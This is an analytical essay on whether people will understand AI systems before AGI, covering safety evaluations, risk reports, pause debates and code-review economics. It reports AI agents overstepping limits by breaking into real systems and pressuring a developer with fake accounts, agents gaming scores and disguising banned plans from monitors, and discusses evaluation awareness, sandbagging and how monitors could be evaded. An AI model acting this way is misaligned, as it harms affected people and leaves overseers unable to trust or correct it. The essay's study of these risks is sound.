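Believing it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In the four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones can damage them while carrying out the exercise.

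In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

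OpenAI's strongest result for Astra has the same ambiguity. The company used the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as the basis for a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that Sol, running without its production safeguards, overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. That difference is much too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, but a model that recognised the test and behaved well for that reason would also score zero. Researchers are less likely to detect this if the model writes less about whether it is being tested. Rerunning the test with Astra's awareness of being tested suppressed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a good way to tell whether Astra behaves better in general or only when it recognises a test.

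### Anthropic's case for safety without full understanding

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed attempt so far to argue from this kind of evidence that a model is safe enough. The 186-page document covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one, "Model 2", that Anthropic uses only internally. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that any bad tendencies in the models are unlikely to lead to catastrophe by any of eight routes, which include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying themselves out of the company. It doesn't try to show that the models have no bad tendencies.

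The argument divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that appear only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). For each, the risk is:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Eight claims then fill in the terms.

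| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | In tests, they are bad at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of the chain of thought, disguising actions and choosing when to misbehave |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour so far seems to come from trying too hard to finish a task |
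| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models didn't show it, models that researchers deliberately misaligned were easy to spot, and neither the training process nor the alignment tests point to it |
| Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, which Anthropic trusts less here, and doubt that current models could complete every step of a catastrophe |
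| Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would have to try repeatedly, and monitors would catch at least one attempt |
| Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Little direct evidence |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | The eight routes are the ones Anthropic could think of |
| The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting a hidden flaw is difficult, and few people would have a motive |

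Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. For example, finding no bad behaviour in earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it. He thinks the models probably lack such capabilities for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model that had them could do badly in those on purpose. He takes some reassurance from methods that examine a model's internals, such as natural language autoencoders.

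The effect on the claim about repeated attempts is easy to work out. If a model makes n attempts, a share m of them happen where monitors are watching, and the monitors catch a share d of those, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − m × d)ⁿ

If a model makes ten attempts, 80% of them in monitored places, and monitors catch half of those, the chance of catching at least one is 99.4%. If the model hides its reasoning well enough that monitors catch only one in 20 of the attempts in monitored places, the chance falls to about a third. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that chooses when to act would make the attempts that monitors are least likely to catch.

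Anthropic's recent record does little to support the claim. The fourth of its cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic can be so sure it would notice something subtler, when it overlooked its models' internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a search. The comparison is a little unfair, because an outside partner ran those evaluations, while the claim is mainly about use inside Anthropic. But the incidents were attacks on real computer systems, which ought to be easier to spot than a model putting slightly too little effort into safety research.

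Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness might be more common, that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful, and that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes several objections like these without changing its conclusions. But Anthropic did raise its overall rating from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. It published the risk report before reviewing the transcripts from AISI's test.

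The report includes a review by Claude, which raised the concern that training might have tuned the models to the alignment tests. The criticism is sensible, although Claude can hardly count as an independent reviewer of its own safety.

#### How much METR's review adds

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which came out in October, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without separate access to the models or the data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor edits in response to its feedback and changed none of their conclusions.

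In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up their verdict as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low. METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different section of Anthropic's February report, which covered the risk of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

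In May, the public reasons for accepting the conclusion without accepting the argument for it were mostly about what the model couldn't do. Such reasons stop applying as models improve, so the next report will need a better argument to earn the same rating. Anthropic's case is fairly convincing for models that are bad at hiding things. Astra comes from another company, but it suggests that models can get much better at hiding things in a single generation.

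### What investigators can learn afterwards

If tests and monitoring both fail, investigators can still examine the records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR investigated the following month. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that this and other recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning traces and logs, because current AI systems are still relatively bad at concealment.

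Records like these can show what the agents did, in what order, and what they wrote about it. Their motives are harder to establish, because an agent's written reason may not be what caused its action. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Mowshowitz calls most of the damage incidental but thinks one could still describe the hack itself as intentional harm. Both descriptions fit an agent that wanted a good score and didn't care whether it harmed anyone.

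Investigators could extend the rerun test for explanations of single actions by telling the agents in half the runs exactly how the scoring works. If break-ins became much rarer in those runs, curiosity about the scoring would be a good explanation for them. However, large groups of agents that influence one another are hard to rerun faithfully, and reruns of such an incident would need a convincing copy of the internet in place of the real one.

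Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows that the same records can support different explanations. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, says the company blamed the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. A misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems but not why it attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

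Examining a model's internals can rule out some innocent explanations for its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicate that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, it is aware that they are transgressive. Ignorance of the rules is therefore not a good explanation for these actions, but a model's knowing that an action breaks a rule is very different from its having a lasting goal of its own.

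### Whether this understanding is growing or shrinking

Companies now collect far more evidence about what their models do. OpenAI has extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute, and Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. But a given amount of written reasoning seems to reveal less than it used to. In the clearest comparison, between Sol and Astra, the more capable model's reasoning reveals less, and Mythos Preview's unwritten suspicions also suggest a decline. On present evidence, the understanding we get from written reasoning is probably shrinking as capability rises, even though people and machines are reading more transcripts.

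This trend comes from only two companies and a few generations of models, which is too little to establish a general rule. The evidence for it would be much stronger if the next models scored lower again with the same monitor on equally difficult tasks, or if researchers caught one of them hiding its reasoning without being told to. The evidence would be much weaker if controllability fell back towards Sol's 16% in a model more capable than Astra, or if models behaved just as well with their awareness of tests suppressed. A fall in reported incidents would be weak evidence of improvement, because either better behaviour or better concealment could cause it.

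The time it takes to discover an incident is more informative, provided that companies also report the ones they find late. Rein links to an OpenAI case in which an agent found a way to reach an external chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Rein also warns that a capable agent might tamper with the records, and argues that companies should protect the systems that store and display them as carefully as any other critical security system.

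## How to estimate whether understanding will come before AGI

Whether people will understand AI before AGI arrives depends on two dates that nobody knows, so the answer has to be a probability. Let U be the date when people reach a stated level of understanding, and A the date when an AI with a stated capability exists. If the two dates are independent, the chance that understanding comes first is:

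P(U < A) = ∫ f(t) × S(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of U, so f(t) dt is the chance that people reach the stated level during a very short interval at time t. S(t) is the chance that the capability still doesn't exist at that time. Multiplying f(t) dt by S(t) gives the chance that people reach the level during that interval and before the capability exists. The integral adds these chances over all future times.

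Forecasters have put a lot of work into estimating S(t), but hardly anyone has tried to estimate f(t). Using a published forecast for S(t) requires the entire curve for a single definition of AGI, because a median leaves out the late tail, where researchers have the most time. Estimating f(t) requires a test that people could pass or fail on a particular day, such as finding 80% of the planted flaws in the best public model. Without such a test, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether U had already happened.

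### Amodei's dates and the lead he would spend

In April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become reliable (an "MRI for AI") between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. To narrow the gap, he proposed that the United States and other democracies stay ahead of China through export controls on chips, then use part of their lead to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. He believed that well-enforced controls could give them a one- or two-year lead.

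On these figures, the lead is too short. In the best case, powerful AI is possible in 2027, a two-year delay holds it back until 2029, and the MRI works in 2030, a year too late. In the worst case, powerful AI is possible in 2026, a one-year delay holds it back until 2027, and the MRI works in 2035, eight years too late.

This subtraction probably exaggerates the gap, because it compares an early date for capability with a cautious date for understanding. "As soon as" 2026 or 2027 is the earliest date, not the median, while someone who bets strongly on a range is presumably much more than 50% sure of it. If Amodei's median for powerful AI was 2029, a two-year lead would last until 2031, which is inside his range for the MRI. He also points out that the race isn't all-or-nothing, because every advance in interpretability lets people find more problems.

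The US may not have a lead over China when someone wants to use it to slow down. Amodei expected that without export controls, the two countries would reach powerful AI at the same time, which he thought would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

### A worked example with constant yearly chances

The simplest way to fill in both curves is to assume that each event has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. The medians in this example are illustrations, not forecasts. AGI has a median of 1.5 years from now, or mid-2028. Understanding has a median of six years, or late 2032, near the middle of Amodei's range. These medians correspond to a 37% chance of AGI each year and an 11% chance of understanding. With constant chances, the integral simplifies to:

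P(U < A) = median for AGI / (median for AGI + median for understanding)

That gives 1.5 / 7.5 = 0.20, so understanding comes first one time in five.

| Change to the example | Chance that understanding comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Research on understanding goes twice as fast | 0.33 |
| Capability alone halts for two years | 0.37 |
| Both of these | 0.58 |
| The median for AGI is mid-2040 | 0.69 |

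The halt gives researchers two years in which AGI can't arrive, and the probability that they succeed in that time is 1 − 2^(−2/6), or about 0.21. If they don't, the race restarts with the old odds, which adds 0.79 × 0.20, or about 0.16. If the halt were the only change, it would have to last about four years to raise the overall probability of success to 50%, and 18 years to raise it to 90%.

The same calculation works if the deadline is the transformation of the world instead of AGI. If slow adoption delays that transformation until two years after AGI, the probability that understanding comes first is again 0.37, without any halt. The extra years count only if people can still change course during them.

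The last row uses Erdil's median for full automation. Giving that date and the original 1.5 years equal weight yields a probability of about 0.45 that understanding comes first, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the late date. In this model, when understanding comes first, it is usually because AGI is slow to arrive, and only rarely because understanding is quick.

### What the example leaves out

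An 11% chance of understanding AI systems within the coming year is generous, given how little of a model researchers can explain today. If understanding takes at least one more year and the median stays at six years, the probability that it comes before AGI falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

The two dates aren't independent either. AI that automates research could bring both forward, and a shortage of chips could push both back. If a shared cause multiplies both waiting times by the same factor, the answer stays at 0.20, because only the ratio of the medians matters. A breakthrough in understanding might also show developers how to build better models, which would bring AGI forward. To allow for such links, S(t) has to become the chance that AGI comes later than t given that understanding arrives at t, and nobody has the data to estimate that chance.

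Understanding the best model also takes more work as models grow. Suppose that understanding today's best model would take six years, and that each year of progress in capability adds another half-year of work. Researchers then close the gap by only half a year every year and need 12 years to catch up, which lowers the chance that understanding comes before AGI to 0.11. If each year of progress added a full year of work, they would never catch up. A halt in capability helps more under these conditions, because it also stops the remaining work from growing.

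### What AI researchers expected

The nearest thing to a published f(t) comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 912 of the respondents how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice. They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision itself is right. The median answer was "unlikely" (10% to 40%). Only 20% of respondents gave it better than even odds.

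The worked example happens to agree with the survey, since a median of six years from now implies about a 21% chance by the end of 2028. But the survey question is about a different kind of understanding. A user could know why a model made one choice even if no one could audit the whole model, and auditors might have tools that users never get.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, so they expected trustworthy explanations and human-level capability at about the same time. AI has since solved famous maths problems decades earlier than they forecast, but there has been no comparable progress towards trustworthy explanations.

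### Whether AI can speed up understanding

Research on understanding AI might go much more than twice as fast if AI could do most of it. Cotra told Wiblin in October 2025 that society needs a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates, and researchers at Anthropic have since tried this on a small scale. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with minimal human help, reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

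The largest test came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models, with two to seven billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was:

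share of gap closed = (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

The agents had to improve a model's scores on several benchmarks at once without making it worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The share of the gap that their best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). The methods also improved on the original models' scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

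Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. The comparison is tilted toward the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each agent team's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The difference in cost may be more important, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

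In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If that result holds for later generations, each model could help align the next.

But the agents changed models' behaviour without having to explain it. A method can stop a model from lying on five benchmarks without revealing why it lied. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment work that has a clear score, and weaker evidence that it can speed up interpretability. Some interpretability work, such as finding planted flaws, has a clear score, and agents could presumably work on it in the same way. Somebody would still have to design the tests. Chen and colleagues leave that to people, and models did badly at it in METR's November tests.

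#### Who checks the automated researchers

In the August study, other copies of Claude did most of the checking. Before each training run, an Opus 4.8 monitor read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another monitor compared the code with a short paper that the agent had to write before it saw any results. People can read these papers too, but reading all 1,601 at half an hour each would take one person about 20 weeks of full-time work.

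A final check of the agents' records, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random noise. In eight, an agent had disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. A model as hard to read as GPT-6 Astra might not reveal them. If the monitor and the researcher are the same model, they could also share blind spots.

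Research is harder to check when it has no objective score, as when it tries to explain a model's motives. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgment lets their errors through.

Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so experiments on them can't finish in 30 minutes. In the worked example, the odds stay at 0.20 if AI speeds up capability research and research on understanding equally. They fall to 0.14 if AI makes capability research three times as fast but research on understanding only twice as fast.

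### Why Irving and Christiano want a pause

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the estimate is precise, and it reflects how many of these disputes remain open.

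His technical argument is clearer in an interview with Reed, recorded in June. Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level, and all the existing evidence comes from models that are still below it in important ways. He gives the example of DeepMind's Sparrow model, which had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Developers who accidentally build a weak model can also try again, but they may not get a second attempt after a serious enough alignment failure.

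If Irving is right, tests on existing models can't produce understanding before AGI, because the systems people most need to understand won't exist until AGI arrives. Understanding could come first only if theory or small-scale experiments predicted what happens above human level, which his new organisation, Resolution, is working on. The Sparrow story is weak evidence for a phase shift, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but his point that the data doesn't exist yet is harder to answer.

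Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If that chance stayed the same each year, the median time to superintelligence would be 1.7 years, close to the 1.5 in the worked example. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and he doesn't think any current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

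Christiano wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Theft is a serious problem for Amodei's plan to use a lead over China, because the lead disappears if China can steal the most advanced model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the pause as lasting until alignment is ready as well as security. That could take far longer, because companies largely know how to improve security if they accept the expense, but nobody knows how long alignment will take.

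Other proposals would slow capability without stopping it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants superintelligence to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one year. Moving the median for AGI from 1.5 years to ten raises the chance in the example to 0.63. Dean Ball, who signed an August letter on "pacing" AI, wants something much milder, a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. That would help researchers little if they are already falling behind at today's rate.

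### The case against slowing down

Erdil argued in his discussion with Kokotajlo that it is too early to pause. Patel subtitled the discussion "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil's timeline also makes a pause less valuable. With his 2040 median, a two-year halt raises the chance that understanding comes first from 0.69 to 0.76, less than half the gain it would bring with a median of 1.5 years. Two people could value understanding equally and still disagree about a pause just because they expect AGI at different times.

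Arvind Narayanan doubts that everything depends on getting the answers in advance. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he assumes that society can build defences as it encounters stronger AI, and that clear warning signs will come before it is too late. Cotra replies that powerful misaligned systems might work together, in which case people couldn't rely on some AIs to keep others in check.

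The Hugging Face break-in gives each of them some support. It was a clear warning before any catastrophe, but a group of agents carried it out. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a pause or slowdown as fairly likely after that incident and others, which is roughly how Narayanan's warning signs should work. The post's author had advocated a pause but became more wary of one after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs.

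Slowing down would also delay the benefits of better AI. Irving admits this trade-off but thinks the loss is bearable, because people have barely learned to use the models they have, and the economy could keep growing for years without new ones. Some opponents worry that a pause would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Her argument is weaker if fear keeps the pause going, because people can remember the benefits and still be afraid.

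Coordination is another obstacle. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow the most advanced work substantially, but he complains that none of the company heads want to hear this argument.

A halt could slow down the research it is supposed to help, because researchers would have no new models to study or work with. If research on understanding ran at half speed during a two-year halt, the chance in the example that understanding comes first would be 0.29 instead of 0.37. This is a reason to pause later, once AI can do more of the safety research, but AGI might arrive before the pause. If the same halt began a year from now, with research at its normal speed, the chance would again be 0.29, because in about 35% of cases AGI would arrive before both understanding and the halt. Waiting a year for better AI assistants would do as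 well as halting now only if they made the research about twice as fast during the halt.

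## Whether capability or understanding limits what AI changes

If people don't understand AI in time, it may spread slowly because people are afraid to rely on it, or it may spread just as fast but less safely. Which happens depends on what limits AI's effects now.

A binding constraint is the factor that currently limits an outcome. You can find it by relaxing one factor while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the outcome changes. A bakery with one oven and five bakers won't sell more bread if it hires a sixth baker, but it will if it buys a second oven. The idea comes from Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints. Dubach applies it to software in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, arguing that speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck doesn't raise output.

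A firm could test whether capability or understanding limits what it gets from AI. It would first use a better model while its staff check the model's work exactly as before. Then it would go back to the old model and make that model's work easier to check. If output rises only with the better model, capability is the limit, and if it rises only with easier checking, understanding is. The answer may differ between writing code and treating patients, and it can change as AI improves.

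### Where the extra code goes

Software firms have nearly run the first half of the test by adopting agents that write code while people kept doing most of the review. At most firms, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the main program.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies this with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted agents at different times, so the two economists compared the change at adopters with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. The difference between the two excludes anything that affected all the firms alike. The method assumes that, without agents, adopters would have changed as the other firms did. They argue that this is reasonable because the timing of adoption depended partly on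 how long security checks and legal approval took, which probably has little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

The paper, updated on 14 November, now covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
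| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished pieces of work | +13.7%, of borderline statistical significance |
| Time from submitting a change to approval | +56.1% |
| Reviewers' comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Finished work grew by a little over a third as much as pull requests did. Much of the rest was waiting for approval. The average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate times how long each one stays. The arrival rate rose by a factor of 1.357 and the waiting time by a factor of 1.561, which multiply to about 2.1, so roughly twice as many changes were awaiting approval at any moment.

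The August version, which used data up to March, found no significant increase in finished work and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Its estimate for lines of code was also lower, at 30%. Firms are now producing more code, and somewhat more of it seems to end up in finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were just taking on bigger pieces of work, which a simple count would miss, and found no sign of it.

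The queue may be a problem of capability rather than understanding. Reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision, so agents that wrote better code would shorten it. But even flawless code has to wait until somebody has good reason to believe it is flawless. Woodruff adds that 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, which means that a firm can't quickly get more review by hiring. These firms lack people who understand the program and the proposed change. Tracing circuits inside the model that wrote the change would not help a reviewer much.

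Nobody has run the second half of the test on real firms, but Chen and Stratton simulated it. If review keeps its current pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. They built the model around a review bottleneck, so it is no surprise that faster review raises output more, and the size of the gap depends on five years of assumptions.

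Another study found that the gains from AI also shrank between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each with a similar user from a year earlier. The full set of AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

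They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, that gives:

output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling both kinds of work doubles output. Doubling only the AI work raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI work raises it by just 26%.

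Some of the limit may come from factors other than AI or its reviewers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

### Two ways to cut review

Let r be the share of a job that consists of human review, and s the number of times faster AI does everything else. Then:

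speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

| Human review's share of the job | AI's speed on the rest | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 30% | 100 times | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

If human review makes up 30% of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast as people, review is the main limit on the overall speed-up. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.3, while cutting review to 10% raises it to 5.3. But if AI is only twice as fast as people, raising its speed to ten times helps far more than cutting review does. Understanding can therefore become the limit just because AI has improved, even if people understand it no less than before.

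A firm can shorten review by helping reviewers understand more, for instance with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make a change easier to follow. It can also shorten review by having them check less. The formula gives the same result either way, and Woodruff points out that a manager's dashboard would too, since both make approvals faster. A firm could tell the difference by adding known faults to the review queue. If reviewers get faster and still catch as many of these faults, they understand more.

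There is decent evidence that firms are checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached that target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

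Yet the company didn't undo more changes than before, and the number of later fixes stayed flat. These results give some support to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can now do everything human review is for, and that making people approve AI's code only creates an appearance of assurance. However, firms only undo changes whose faults somebody has noticed, and engineers also learn what their colleagues' code does by reviewing it. A company could lose that knowledge for years before the loss affected its bug counts.

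Elsewhere the picture is mixed:

- *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a vendor's data on 22,000 developers. Between the periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and 31.3% more changes went in with no review at all.
- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review.
- Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, but equally so in projects without agents.

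At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, reviewers slowed down and commented more, and bug reports did not change significantly. Woodruff had expected rubber-stamping and admits being wrong about the typical firm, though firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The company studied by He and colleagues had also set a target that quick approvals helped it meet.

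### When checking costs more than it saves

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect human verification to become the scarce resource across the whole economy. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but verifying the result takes human time and experience, which hardly get cheaper. AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs, they will cheaply do more and more work that is too expensive to check.

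Firms may rationally stop checking AI output if they bear only part of the damage from errors. Suppose one output in 100 contains an error, each error does $10,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $2,000, and a $50 check would catch any error. Skipping the check costs the firm an average of $20 per output, so it skips. But the total damage averages $100 per output, so checking would be better for society as a whole. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, it would check.

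Catalini and colleagues also expect people's ability to verify to shrink. Beginners learn to judge work by doing the routine jobs that AI is taking over, and experts who write down what they know help to train their own replacements. The Jellyfish data show no significant fall in employment so far, but total headcounts don't measure how many beginners firms are training.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that verification must stay expensive. Computers checked every step of the Riemann proof before people understood it, so checking can get cheap too if someone can state exactly what counts as correct. For most office work, no such statement exists. Catalini and colleagues warn that using a second AI as the checker gives false confidence when both AIs miss the same errors.

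*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes checking agents' code with a combination of different kinds of evidence. This is a middle course between having one model approve another's work and having a person read every line, which would limit agents to human reading speed. A risky change might have to pass automatic code analysis, tests written partly by people and a security check, and then run for a small group of users before everyone gets it. This seems the most promising way to reduce human review without just checking less, since one method may catch what another misses.

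In some fields, the law requires people to understand how a decision was made. Amodei gives the example of mortgages, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions and so can't legally rely on a model they can't see inside. He adds that firms avoid AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because they can't put limits on its errors. But a lender can often use a simple statistical model for the decision and let AI handle the paperwork. A lender could also give a plausible reason unrelated to the model's answer, unless the regulator tests whether the stated reason affected the decision.

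### What AI can't yet do reliably

Better checking doesn't help with work that AI fails at. Models designed AI evaluations for METR, which found none of them useful, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. At Google DeepMind, people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which seems to reflect limited capability more than limited time to check.

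An agent may also be able to do a job but not do it reliably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from capability. Its criteria for reliability include whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes when conditions change, and can tell when it is likely to fail. Greater capability doesn't automatically improve any of these. Small differences in reliability matter a lot in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9% raises that to about 90%.

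Reliability also affects how much people need to check. If an agent could accurately flag the tenth of its work most likely to be wrong, reviewers could focus on that tenth. A firm would still need evidence that the flags were accurate before it skipped the rest.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Factories had electricity for nearly 40 years before it clearly showed up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because letting them learn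 by trial and error would have caused crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so in their account the speed at which organisations change limits AI's effects, rather than its capability. The practical consequence, according to a later post on their site AI as Normal Technology, is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene after a company has built it.

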